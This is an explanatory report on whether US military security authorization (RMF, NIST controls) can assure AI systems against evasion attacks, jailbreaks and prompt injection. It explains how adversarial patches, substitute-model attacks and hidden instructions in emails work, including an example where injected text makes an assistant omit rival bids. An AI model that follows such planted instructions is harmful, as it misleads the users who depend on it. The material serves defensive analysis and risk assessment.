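# Can compliance with security controls assure military AI against attacks that have no complete fix?

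## How a military AI system is authorized, and the attacks at issue

Before the US military may run a computer system, a senior official must decide that its remaining security risk is acceptable and sign that decision, which is called an authorization to operate. The requirement covers payroll databases, weapons control software, and systems built around AI models. Its legal basis is the Federal Information Security Management Act, which makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the systems that the agency, or a contractor on its behalf, uses or operates.

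The official usually does not test the system personally, but decides from a file of documents, much of which records the system's safeguards. US government security staff call these safeguards controls and pick them by number from a public catalog. Control CA-8, for instance, is penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system as an attacker would. This process was developed for ordinary software, where a known flaw usually has a repair and an official can insist on it. Some attacks on AI models have no known complete repair, because they exploit the way a trained model reads its input and do not require a bug in the code. A system can therefore have every control on its list and still be vulnerable to these attacks.

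### The governing instruction

The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), the most important rule here, sets the policy, responsibilities and procedures for authorizing systems across the department. It replaced a 2014 instruction on July 19, 2022. Because the department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, its documents may call the rule DoDI 8510.01 or DoWI 8510.01.

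Instruction 8510.01 still appears to be in force in late 2026, although the Department of War (2025) has since announced a new five-phase scheme for managing cybersecurity risk. The department still listed the instruction in its policy library in July 2026. CSIAC's *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart*, kept by one of the department's information centers, has no entry between January 2024 and August 3, 2026 that records a successor. In late August, the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office's *Risk Management* page still directed programs preparing to adopt AI to 8510.01.

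One document is weak evidence to the contrary. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since September 8, refers to "risk management processes" in general and never cites 8510.01. Its drafters may have wanted wording that would still apply if 8510.01 were replaced. But the instruction does rely by name on the department's AI guidance, the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), which is based on 8510.01. An AI program in late 2026 therefore uses 8510.01 for the process and the July 2025 guide for matters specific to AI.

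### Two example systems

Two invented systems make the process easier to follow.

System A is an assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. Staff in a supply office use it on an unclassified network. It reads email and documents from outside the department, and it can call tools, meaning its output can make other software search a shared drive, book a meeting or send a message.

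System B is an image classifier, a model trained on labeled pictures to sort new ones. It checks each frame of video from a small drone and flags vehicles for a human analyst. The drone films the roads around a base, and the classifier runs on a ground station connected to an Army network.

According to ExecutiveGov's *Army CIO Issues Interim Cybersecurity Guidance for Small UAS* (2026), an Army memo of February 5, 2026 bars drones of 55 pounds or less from the department's network unless they have both an authorization to operate and a separate authority to connect. A drone that never connects to an Army network can go without formal authorization if it meets the memo's other requirements, and the memo does not cover drones that gather intelligence. An authorizing official may therefore review a classifier on a connected drone but not the same classifier, with the same weaknesses, on a drone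 that stays off the network.

### Who signs for what

Three people carry out the process. The system owner is responsible for buying or building the system and running it. The owner signs the security plan, which lists the system's required controls and describes how it meets each one, and the plan of action, which records known weaknesses.

The assessor judges whether the controls are in place, work as intended and produce the security result they were chosen for. The assessor records these findings in an assessment report and signs for them. A system can still be authorized after a damning report, because someone else decides whether to accept the risk.

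The authorizing official reads the plan, the report and the plan of action together, weighs them against the mission, and signs to accept the risk that remains after the controls are applied, which security staff call residual risk. If System A leaks a contract file next year, the authorizing official will have accepted that possibility. The Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office includes the identity of this official on its short list of things an AI program should know about itself.

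### The steps in order

The framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. After some preparation, it has six steps: categorize the system, select controls, implement them, assess them, authorize the system, and monitor it. In *Continuous delivery, continuous advantage*, an opinion piece, Kroger (2026), a defense software contractor with a commercial interest in the subject, describes the same steps and blames the framework's reputation for slowness on the people who misuse it. He asks for controls to be assessed "for effectiveness" and for authorization "based on actual risk".

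To categorize a system, its owner rates the harm that would follow if outsiders read its information (a loss of confidentiality), if someone altered it (integrity), or if it were unavailable when people needed it (availability). Each of the three is rated low, moderate or high. The Department of Defense expects confidentiality and integrity to come first for most AI systems, with availability also counting where troops depend on timely information. The owner of System B would probably worry most about integrity, since the worst thing the system can produce is a false picture of the road. For System A, confidentiality matters more. A model that summarizes can combine fifty harmless documents into something more sensitive than any one of them, so the department advises owners to re-examine an AI system's outputs and rating at least every time its authorization comes up for renewal.

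A system's ratings determine its baseline, the subset of a catalog of security controls that it starts with. NIST publishes the catalog as Special Publication 800-53 and groups the controls into families with two-letter codes, such as AC for access control, AU for audit and SR for supply chain risk. A number in parentheses marks an enhancement, a stricter or more specific form of a control, as in SA-11(1), which concerns analysis of a developer's code. For national security systems, roughly those that serve military, intelligence or classified purposes, the baselines are in Instruction 1253 of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSSI 1253). It treats the three ratings separately, so a system with high integrity needs and low availability needs gets a demanding set of controls for integrity and a light set for availability. Since an October 2023 memorandum, Defense Department organizations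 have had to choose controls from CNSSI 1253 for all their systems, whether or not they are national security systems. CNSSI 1253 applies to both example systems.

A baseline is general, and an overlay adjusts it for a particular technology or use by adding controls, removing some, or spelling out how to apply them. Intelligence systems have had an overlay for years, but AI systems do not have one yet. In 2025, NIST started a project to write AI overlays for five situations, three of which resemble the examples here. An assistant built on a language model and a single AI agent (a model that acts through tools) resemble System A, and a predictive model that an organization uses and fine-tunes resembles System B. By October 20, 2026, the date of the latest update to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project had published a concept paper and an annotated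 outline for predictive models, but no finished overlay. The title follows an executive order of September 29, 2026, under which federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". In the control catalog, SI also stands for the System and Information Integrity family, so SI-4 is a control for monitoring systems and is unrelated to the executive order.

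Until an AI overlay exists, system owners in the Department of Defense have the 2025 guide, which matches threats to controls for each phase of an AI system's life. The department lets those responsible decide which entries are appropriate and feasible. Adjusting the baseline in this way is called tailoring. An owner must record any departure from the baseline in the security plan, where the authorizing official can see it, and may not use tailoring to skip steps or take on "unmanageable risks". The hosting arrangement can also add controls. If System A runs in a commercial cloud and handles unclassified information that the government withholds from the public, the cloud provider must meet department-specific controls beyond those required for ordinary federal approval.

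Staff implement the selected controls by setting up accounts, switching on logging, encrypting the storage and locking down the configuration. A system can also inherit controls, so System A can take credit for the guards that the data center's operator already has on its doors.

The assessor then goes through the controls and reports what is missing or weak. Each weakness that the owner cannot fix at once goes into the plan of action and milestones, with the steps that will correct it and their dates. Suppose the assessor finds that System A keeps its activity logs for thirty days when the control calls for a year. The owner records the weakness, plans to buy more storage and sets a date in March. The Department of Defense wants owners to track such risks in the plan of action until they can close them. That is easy enough for log storage, but a weakness that nobody knows how to correct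 fits this format much less well.

Based on the plan, the report and the plan of action, the authorizing official can authorize the system, authorize it with conditions, or refuse. If the technical staff cannot repair a serious flaw before deployment, the official must either refuse or justify authorization in writing, including the risks of using the system with the flaw.

Monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use. Security teams scan the system for known vulnerabilities, apply patches and review its controls at least once a year. For AI systems, the department also wants someone to watch for behavior that differs from what training led people to expect, and for floods of junk input meant to sway the output or run up the cost of monitoring. An authorizing official may accept the risk of leaving an AI system unmonitored, but must document and justify that decision too.

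### The model has no authorization of its own

The language model is the part of System A most likely to go wrong, but no official signs an authorization for it. The 2025 guide requires authorization for the infrastructure layer, meaning the servers, software and network defenses that host the model, but not for AI models themselves. The Department of Defense compares this layer to a security wrapper.

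The model goes through a shorter procedure called Assess Only, in its Assess and Incorporate variant. The cybersecurity team assesses the model and collects the evidence: where it came from, how its makers trained it, what the security scans found, how it did in testing, and a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of its components. That evidence becomes part of the host's authorization package. The assessor reviews the combined package, and the authorizing official makes one decision about the whole. System B goes through the same procedure, with its ground station as the host. If its flags fed a weapon, the weapon system would need the full process and would also be subject to the department's separate directive on autonomy in weapons.

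It makes sense to authorize the system rather than the model, because a model is a file of numbers that does nothing until a machine runs it, and the damage it can do depends on what that machine lets it reach. The same language model is less dangerous in a chat window than in System A, where it can send messages. Models also change more often than servers do. Adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorization, provided the cybersecurity team has checked that the model brings no unacceptable risk. The vendor of System A might replace the model several times during one authorization. Each time, the authorizing official makes the final decision on whether a new authorization decision is needed, and should base it on whether the level of risk has changed.

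Authorization therefore depends on the evidence about the model, but the guidance calls for test results without specifying which tests or what scores would suffice. The department concedes that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" on what is sufficient. Under the guidance, authorizing officials are not responsible for a model's performance, though performance figures should inform their decisions. The line between performance and security is clear enough with ordinary software, but it blurs with System B. If the classifier misses a truck because of dust on the lens, the error is a matter of performance, but if the driver painted a pattern on the roof to cause the same error, it is a security failure for which the official is responsible.

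### Three attacks

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. For example, a student might change the pixels of a cat photograph too slightly for the eye to notice, and a classifier that had labeled the picture a cat would now label it a toaster. The change can also be visible or physical, such as a sticker or a coat of paint. Painting the truck's roof is an evasion attack on System B, and it requires no access to the Army's network.

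In a jailbreak, a user gets a language model to do what its developer or operator has forbidden. For example, a museum might tell its visitor chatbot to talk only about the collection, and a visitor might get it to write a limerick about football by wrapping the request in an elaborate pretend game. With System A, the user would be someone in the supply office with a valid account who gets the assistant to produce what the office has ruled out.

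In a prompt injection attack, a third party plants instructions in material that a language model will read, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. For example, the author of a recipe page could add white text on a white background telling any AI that reads the page to end its summary with the word "banana". A cook who asks her assistant for a summary then gets the recipe followed by "banana", and may have no idea why. System A is exposed to this attack because its purpose is to read what strangers send. Because it also has tools, an attack could affect its actions as well as its text.

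None of the three attacks requires the attacker to steal a password or defeat a firewall. The malicious input arrives through the camera, chat box or mailbox that the owner set up to receive input. The department's guide lists both evasion and injection attacks as threats, so an authorizing official in 2026 should already know about them.

### The question

MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reported that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, told a conference on September 9, 2026, that "compliance doesn't equal security." She was talking about a program that certifies contractors, which is separate from the authorization of systems, but the remark applies here too. An owner can satisfy every control selected for System A or System B, and an assessor can confirm it, but the attacks may still work. On one view, the authorizing official can sign once the residual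 risk is documented and accepted, meaning that the file describes the weakness and what limits the damage, and a responsible person knowingly decides that the mission is worth the risk. On the other view, the official should also require measured robustness, meaning resistance to attack shown in tests with a record of who the attacker was, how much effort the attacker could use and how many attempts the testers made.

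## Why these attacks have no known complete fix

Suppose a vendor learns that a coding error in its mail server lets strangers in. The vendor fixes the code and publishes a patch, which the system's owner installs. A scanner then compares the version on the server with a list of vulnerable versions and finds no match, so the owner can close the entry in the plan of action. This process works because someone found the code that made the program do something its designers never intended.

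When a classifier misses a painted truck, there is no faulty line of code to patch. The code runs as written, and the model's millions of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are the ones that training produced. The vendor can retrain the model, and the new version may resist the pattern that fooled the old one. But no scanner can confirm that the weakness is gone, because nobody has a list of the patterns that would still fool the model.

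An authorizing official has good reason to ask whether a complete fix is impossible or has not yet been found, because if one is possible, it may arrive while the system is in service. The evidence differs for evasion attacks, prompt injection and jailbreaks, and a proof about one does not settle the question for the others.

### How a tiny change alters a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 values in all, which programs usually scale to run from 0 to 1. In an evasion attack, the attacker looks for a change d to this list x, of size at most e, such that the classifier's label f(x + d) differs from the original label f(x). The attacker can often choose which wrong label comes out, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues,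 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI models and defenses against them.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed with the simplest kind of classifier how such changes can exist without any bug. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the products to get a score. Say that a score above zero means "truck". An attacker who knows the weights can raise the score by nudging every value by the same small amount e, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Every nudge then pushes the score in the same direction. If there are n values and the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by

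e × m × n.

With 150,528 values, an average weight of 0.01 and a nudge of 0.004 per value, the score rises by about 6. Each nudge is roughly one step on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital photograph, too small for anyone to see. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities in the standard way, a rise from -3 to +3 takes the probability of "truck" from about 5% to about 95%.

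The effect depends on the number of inputs and the direction of each nudge. In a picture with only 100 values, the same nudge would move the score by 0.004. In the full picture, if the attacker chose each direction by tossing a coin, most of the nudges would cancel out and the score would typically move by about 0.016, nearly 400 times less than in the attack. This is why tests on grainy or dusty pictures are a poor guide to evasion attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on pictures with added random noise, and it still misread 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, about the same as after ordinary training (89.4%). When they trained it on adversarial examples instead, the error rate fell to 17.9%, though only against the kind of attack used in training.

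Modern image classifiers are deep neural networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same sums to apply, but later evidence goes against this. A deep network of the common kind is made of many linear pieces joined together, and if the linear account were right, a picture and its adversarial version should fall on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they fell on different pieces, and that the path toward the adversarial version crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. The linear case still shows that a model can be vulnerable when nothing in it is broken, but it probably does not explain why the classifier in System B is vulnerable. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible cause, which is that models rely on features of a picture that predict the label well but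 have little to do with what people see. Researchers have not agreed on the cause, which makes it hard to remove.

Attackers do not need the weights either. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods can fool a classifier by sending it pictures, typically fewer than 1,000, and watching the labels that come back. An attacker can also build a substitute model, find a change to a picture that fools the substitute, and use that change on the real target, which often works. Someone on the road outside the base probably cannot send pictures to System B's ground station, but can train a vehicle classifier at home. Researchers have also made such changes to physical objects, for instance by putting black and white stickers on road signs.

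Real attackers may not use the mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made with crude methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. Attackers don't have to keep their changes small, which is a problem for defenses that assume a small e.

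### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Researchers have proposed many defenses against adversarial examples, and stronger attacks have defeated most of them. Vassilev and colleagues name three that have withstood such attacks. Adversarial training feeds the model adversarial examples with their correct labels. It takes a lot of computation, usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, and offers no guarantee. Formal verification guarantees, by mathematical proof, that no change within a given size can alter the output, but it takes too much computation for large models. Randomized smoothing also gives a guarantee, and it works for models of any size.

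Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much it guarantees. The defender makes many copies of the incoming picture, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the label that wins the most votes. Let s be the strength of the noise (its standard deviation), pA the share of votes for the winning label and pB the share for the runner-up. Then no change smaller than R can alter the result, where

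R = (s/2)(z(pA) - z(pB)).

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left, so z(0.99) is about 2.33 and z(0.01) is about -2.33. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

In the proof, the noisy copies form a cloud around the picture. If the attacker shifts the picture by d, the cloud shifts with it, but when d is small compared with s the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most of the votes must stay the same. Cohen and colleagues found the worst possible classifier that would produce the observed votes and calculated how fast it loses them as d grows. With two labels, its z(pA) falls by d / s, so the winning label keeps its majority until d reaches s × z(pA). A defender cannot extend the guarantee without knowing more about the model, because for any shift bigger than R, some classifier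 would produce the same votes on the original picture and a different answer on the shifted one.

If the noise has strength 0.5 and "truck" gets 99% of the votes to the runner-up's 1%, R is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. Cohen and colleagues explain that a radius of 1.0 would let an attacker change one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80, or a thousand pixels by 8 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values, a radius of 1.16 allows only 0.003 for each. The invisible nudge of 0.004 in the linear example has a total size of about 1.55, so the guarantee does not cover it.

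A patch falls much further outside the guarantee, which ends at 1.16. An attacker who changes every color value in a square of 50 by 50 pixels by 0.5 alters 7,500 values, covering about 5% of the picture. The size of that change is the square root of 7,500 × 0.25, or about 43. To cover the patch with the same share of votes, the defender would need noise of strength about 19, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which would completely obscure the picture.

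Adding noise also lowers accuracy well before that point. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the defense labels correctly with a guarantee, was 49% for a radius of 0.5, 37% for 1.0 and 12% for 3.0. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 67% to 44% over the same range. Later work has combined smoothing with pretrained models that remove noise. The defender also has to estimate the vote from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the defender sets in advance.

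### Certified defenses against patches

For stickers and paint, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal proposed a different defense in *PatchCleanser* (2021), which covers parts of the picture. The defender chooses a set of masks so that at least one completely covers a patch of a given size, wherever it sits. The classifier then labels the picture once with each mask in place. If all the labels agree, the defense returns that label. If some differ from the majority, it adds a second mask to each version that produced a minority label, trying every mask in turn, and accepts that label only if it never changes.

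This guarantees the correct label for any picture that the classifier reads correctly, before an attack, under every pair of masks. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, one mask hides it completely. With that mask on, the attacked picture is identical to the original with the same mask, so the classifier gives the correct label under any second mask. If a different first mask leads to a wrong label, one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label, so the defense rejects the wrong one. The argument holds whatever the attacker prints on the patch, even if the attacker knows everything about the defense.

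On ImageNet, PatchCleanser labels 83.9% of unaltered pictures correctly and has a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). The more recent *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses one round of masking instead of two, which cuts the computation, and reports certified accuracy up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's. Its ImageNet tests used patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the picture, all smaller than the 50 by 50 square above. Bigger patches are harder to defend against. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), which concerns defenses that raise an alarm when they detect a patch, reports that one method's certified accuracy dropped sharply as the patch grew.

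All of these guarantees depend on conditions that the attacker may not meet. The proof in CertMask assumes one rectangular patch whose size the defender knows beforehand. With System B, the same painted roof covers four times as many pixels when the drone flies at half the height, so an owner who relied on such a guarantee would have to state a minimum altitude. A driver can also paint the hood, which adds a second patch that the proof doesn't cover.

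The mask can also hide the object. In a student-led preprint, *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. With a standard classifier and ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of the test images, because a mask over the middle of a speed limit sign hides the digits, making 30, 50 and 80 look alike. Saxena and colleagues retrained the classifier on pictures covered by the defense's own masks, and the certified share rose to 60.0%. They used 2,000 test images, trained each model once and tried only digital patches, so the numbers are preliminary. But the problem probably carries over to System B, because a truck seen from above is mostly roof, so a mask that hides a painted roof hides most of the truck.

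Before the retraining, PatchCleanser slightly reduced accuracy against digital patches aimed at the undefended classifier, from 76.6% to 74.6%. An owner could have installed this defense, which has a published mathematical proof, and received a certificate for only about one picture in twenty.

The certified share is also measured on test pictures whose correct labels the testers already knew. In operation nobody knows the correct label, so the analyst watching System B's video cannot tell which frames belong to the certified share. An owner can truthfully claim only a percentage, for a stated patch size, on a stated set of pictures. That is much less assurance than a patched mail server offers, though it is more than any comparable defense offers for language models.

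### One stream of text

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an old and well-understood flaw in ordinary software, but the difference between them helps explain why prompt injection has no known complete fix. SQL is the language most databases use for commands. A clinic's website might look up appointments by surname, using a program that pastes whatever the visitor types into the middle of an SQL command. A visitor who types a piece of SQL instead of a surname can change what the command does, and perhaps read every patient's record.

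This flaw has a complete fix, called a parameterized query. The programmer sends the database the command first, with an empty slot for the surname, and then sends the surname separately. The database never treats the contents of the slot as a command. A reviewer can search the code for places that still paste text into a command and confirm that none remain.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published a warning against treating prompt injection the same way. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that the fix for SQL injection works because a database handles commands and data differently to begin with. A language model does not. (The author is the Centre's technical director for platforms research. According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never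 go away*, the Centre does not disclose most of its staff's surnames.)

The difference comes from how a language model processes text. It breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When someone in the supply office asks System A to summarize an email, the software around the model joins the operator's standing instructions, the request and the email, in that order, into one sequence of tokens. The model uses the whole sequence to calculate how likely each possible next token is, adds one to the end, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Every token in the sequence can affect every token that follows. The software can put markers between the operator's instructions and the email, and training can make the model give less weight to instructions that come after a certain marker. But the markers are also tokens, and the model has learned from examples how to respond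 to them, so they will work most of the time but not always.

Developers try to defend against prompt injection by detecting injected instructions, training models to prioritize real instructions, or marking which part of the text is data. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks, though they can still lower the success rate of attacks. He is more skeptical of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and he tells buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims to stop prompt injection altogether.

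David C prefers another comparison, the "confused deputy", which is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. System A is a deputy of this kind, because it can send messages from inside the office and a stranger who emails the office cannot. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy by making it check on whose authority it is acting. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because nothing inside the model reliably tracks who asked for what. He therefore wants owners to limit the damage with safeguards outside the model, and to drop any use that cannot tolerate the remaining security risk.

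The fix for SQL injection also took away nothing the clinic needed, because a surname never needs to act as a command. But System A's users sometimes want an email to affect what the assistant does. A clerk may say, "Fill in the form the supplier attached and follow the steps in her message," which the model could not do if it could never act on anything in an email. So even a perfect separation between instructions and data would remove part of what the office wanted the assistant for, and somebody would still have to decide which of the supplier's instructions the clerk meant to approve.

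### Proofs about prompts and filters

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that if training makes a forbidden behavior rare but does not eliminate it, some jailbreak prompt will bring it out.

They treat the model as a mixture of two parts, one that behaves well and one that behaves badly. The bad part starts with a small weight a, the share of the model's unprompted output that comes from it. Each sentence in the prompt shifts the balance between the two parts, in the way that evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses. A sentence typical of the bad part makes it more likely that the bad part will produce what comes next. The number b measures how strongly one such sentence shifts the balance on average, and t is how closely the model has to match the bad part before the attack counts as a success. A prompt of about

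(log(1/a) + log(1/t) + log 4) / b

sentences is then enough, where log is the natural logarithm.

Making the bad behavior rarer does little to stop an attacker, because the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/a. Wolf and colleagues tested models in the LLaMA family on two behaviors, agreeableness and hostility to immigration. They estimated log(1/a) at between 18 and 30, which means that the bad part starts with a weight between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, and b at between 5 and 20. With t set at 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of between one and seven sentences. If further training made the bad behavior a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need at most about one and a half more sentences. Standing instructions at the start of the prompt help somewhat more, since the attack then has to grow in proportion to their length. Generating several answers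 and keeping the best one helps less, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers.

How much this proves depends on whether real models are such mixtures. Wolf and colleagues assume that the two parts are distinct enough to tell apart, that the bad part behaves badly whatever the prompt, and that nobody changes the model's weights after training. They could not extract the bad part from a real model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used that instead. When given attack prompts drawn from the copy, the original drifted toward bad behavior about as the theory predicts. The proof does not apply to a behavior with a probability of exactly zero, but no known training method provably achieves zero. A strict limit on prompt length would help in theory, but System A has to accept whole emails, which are longer than seven sentences. Wolf and colleagues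 had a malicious user in mind, but the theorem does not depend on who wrote the text, so it bears on prompt injection too.

An owner might give up on fixing the model and put a filter around it instead. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in two ways that a filter judging text by its meaning must sometimes fail. One argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1950s result in the theory of computation that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property. A filter meant to block harmful code by working out what the code would do faces that task. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but point out that detecting malicious software is also hard in practice.

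Their other argument holds for text of limited length. Suppose a model can write its answer in a code that the user knows how to decode. A filter that sees only the output cannot distinguish an innocent text from an encoded forbidden one, because for any innocent text there is some code that would turn a forbidden text into it. The filter must therefore block everything or allow everything. The proof assumes that the model can apply the code accurately and that the user may have chosen any code. Language models make mistakes when encoding text, though fewer when they can run programs. Real users also have to choose a code before they know the answer, which is harder than the proof requires. A filter that blocked anything resembling scrambled text would probably stop clumsy attempts, but it would not stop a user who asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combines them later,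 a tactic that Glukhov and colleagues also describe.

They do not prove that input filters are impossible, although such a filter faces the same difficulty when the input contains a program. They also describe a filter that would work, which allows only texts from a list approved in advance. If System A could answer only with one of 40 standard replies, nobody could jailbreak it into saying anything else, but it would be much less useful as an assistant.

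### No fix known, or none possible

Nobody has proved that evasion attacks using changes too small for people to notice are impossible to fix. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a shallow linear classifier cannot keep its answer constant near each training picture while also giving different answers to different pictures, but that a deep network with enough units can in principle represent a function that does both. They knew of no training method sure to find such a function, and there is still no dependable one. Human vision also suggests that a fix is possible, since a person who looks at the nudged photograph still sees a truck, so the picture still contains the information needed for the right answer. For large patches, there must be a limit. Paint that hides the truck from people as well as from the classifier is ordinary camouflage, and no change to the model can recover what the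 camera did not record.

Vassilev and colleagues are more pessimistic about fixes in general. They write that fully robust systems "may be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions". The certified defenses rely on such assumptions, for example that the change is smaller than 1.16 or confined to a single patch of known size. A defender also can't avoid the problem by only detecting and rejecting adversarial examples, because earlier work they cite shows that detecting them reliably is as hard as classifying them correctly.

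The argument that prompt injection has no complete fix is based on how current models work and on expert judgment. David C writes that it is "very possible" that these attacks will never be fully mitigated, which is well short of a proof, and his reasoning applies to models that process everything as one stream of tokens. Someone might build a model that keeps instructions and data apart, although the clerk with the supplier's form would still be a problem. Vassilev and colleagues claim only that current defenses do not fully protect against all the techniques attackers use. They suggest designing systems on the assumption that injection will succeed whenever a model reads untrusted material, for instance by giving separate models different permissions. Such designs can limit what an attack can do even if the model remains vulnerable.

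The case that no complete fix is possible is strongest for jailbreaks, but it covers only particular kinds of defense. Wolf and colleagues show, under their assumptions, that training cannot rule out a successful prompt if it leaves a forbidden behavior with any probability above zero. Glukhov and colleagues show, under theirs, that no filter that judges outputs by their meaning can be complete. Neither theorem limits an owner's ability to keep dangerous information away from the model, or to check who has an account and what they do with it. For example, if System A has no access to a contract file, a jailbreak cannot get the file out of it.

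Vassilev and colleagues discuss both theorems and conclude that testing a system against attack before deployment is still worthwhile. Testing can close off many routes and may make a successful attack take more effort than an attacker is willing or able to put in. The theorems show only that some successful prompt exists, and an authorizing official also needs to know how hard it is to find.

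## Matching the attacks to security controls

An owner who knows that an attack has no complete fix still has to list controls against it in the security plan. For a Department of Defense AI system, the natural place to look for them is the tables at the back of the 2025 tailoring guide. Version 2, dated July 14, 2025, seems to be the latest. In July 2026 the Department of War still listed the guide in its policy library, with the department's new name in the title and no version number.

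The Department of Defense compiled the tables from interviews with its own specialists, its own analysis, and ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems that the nonprofit research organization MITRE maintains. The department calls the tables a reasonable starting point and does not claim they are complete. The main change from the July 2024 first version was to add controls for AI models.

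### Twenty-three threats and one mitigation

The list of threats to a system in use has 23 entries, none with a description. They include "Evade Model" and "Injection Attacks", as well as theft of the model, floods of junk input, and physical access to the equipment. The list does not include jailbreaks. "Injection Attacks" may refer to attacks such as SQL injection rather than prompt injection, since the next two entries, "Broken Authentication/Access Control" and "Misconfiguration", are also standard categories of flaw in ordinary web applications.

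The department lists the same mitigation for all 23 threats, which is to secure the environment where the system operates with configuration control, identification, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. These controls do little to stop a driver who paints a truck's roof to fool System B.

Configuration control stops anyone from replacing the model or changing the ground station's settings without approval, but the driver does neither. Identification confirms who is logging in, and the driver never logs in. Requiring an account does hinder an attacker who wants to send the classifier test pictures and study the labels, but that attacker can practice on a substitute model instead. Cryptography protects the stored weights, which would make the attack easier to design if stolen. It also prevents anyone from altering the video on its way to the ground station, but the camera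 films the painted roof before the drone encrypts the picture.

Scanning searches for known flaws in software, so it won't detect an attack that uses paint. Contingency planning gives the analysts a fallback, such as watching the raw video themselves, but they will use it only if they know that the classifier is failing. Monitoring is the most likely way for them to find out, but when System B misses a truck, it reports an empty road, just as it does on a quiet day, so no alarm goes off. Monitoring could still reveal the problem indirectly, for example if the classifier counts four trucks in a day and the guards at the gate count nine.

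The department evidently relies on monitoring here, because it lists evasion again among three threats for the monitoring phase. Its controls for that phase include trend analysis, CA-7(3), the obvious way to notice a gap like the one between four trucks and nine. But the department recommends it only for the infrastructure, not for the model.

The lack of detail may have been deliberate. In 2024 David McKeown, then the department's chief information security officer, told Federal News Network that his team had written an AI overlay that was less prescriptive than others and "a little bit more vague" about how to implement security. He was probably describing the first version of this guide, although the department publishes it as tailoring guidance rather than an overlay.

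The list of controls for systems in use has about 120 entries, about 100 of them for models. Nothing links particular threats to particular controls, so the owner has to work out which entries apply to the "Evade Model" threat. Eighteen of the entries for models are in the identification and authentication family, and two concern input validation, including SI-10. Vulnerability scanning (RA-5) is also on the list for models.

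Some of the relevant controls limit the model's surroundings, some require the owner or developer to carry out an activity, and some require the system to achieve a result. An attack can succeed despite any of these controls, but the reason depends on the type.

### Controls on the surroundings

AC-6, least privilege, limits people and the programs acting for them to the access their work needs. The department recommends it for the infrastructure and the model. In System A, the owner might give the assistant an account that can open the supply office's shared folder, see its calendar and send messages to addresses inside the office. An assessor can check this by reading the account's permissions.

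Suppose a supplier with a weak bid sends an email containing hidden text that tells any AI reading it to leave out the other bids when it compares prices. When the clerk asks for a comparison, the assistant leaves out the other bids. It opened only files it was allowed to open and sent nothing to anyone, so the owner has fully satisfied AC-6, the least-privilege control, even though the attack worked.

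AC-6 still limits the damage. The same supplier cannot get the assistant to email the other bids to an outside address, because the account cannot send mail there. David C recommends safeguards like this one, which sit outside the model. AC-4, which restricts where information may flow, and SC-7, which guards the system's boundary, are also on the department's list and help in the same way. How much these controls help depends on what the owner says the assistant needs for its work. If the office wants the assistant to answer suppliers, the account must be able to send mail outside, and AC-6 allows that.

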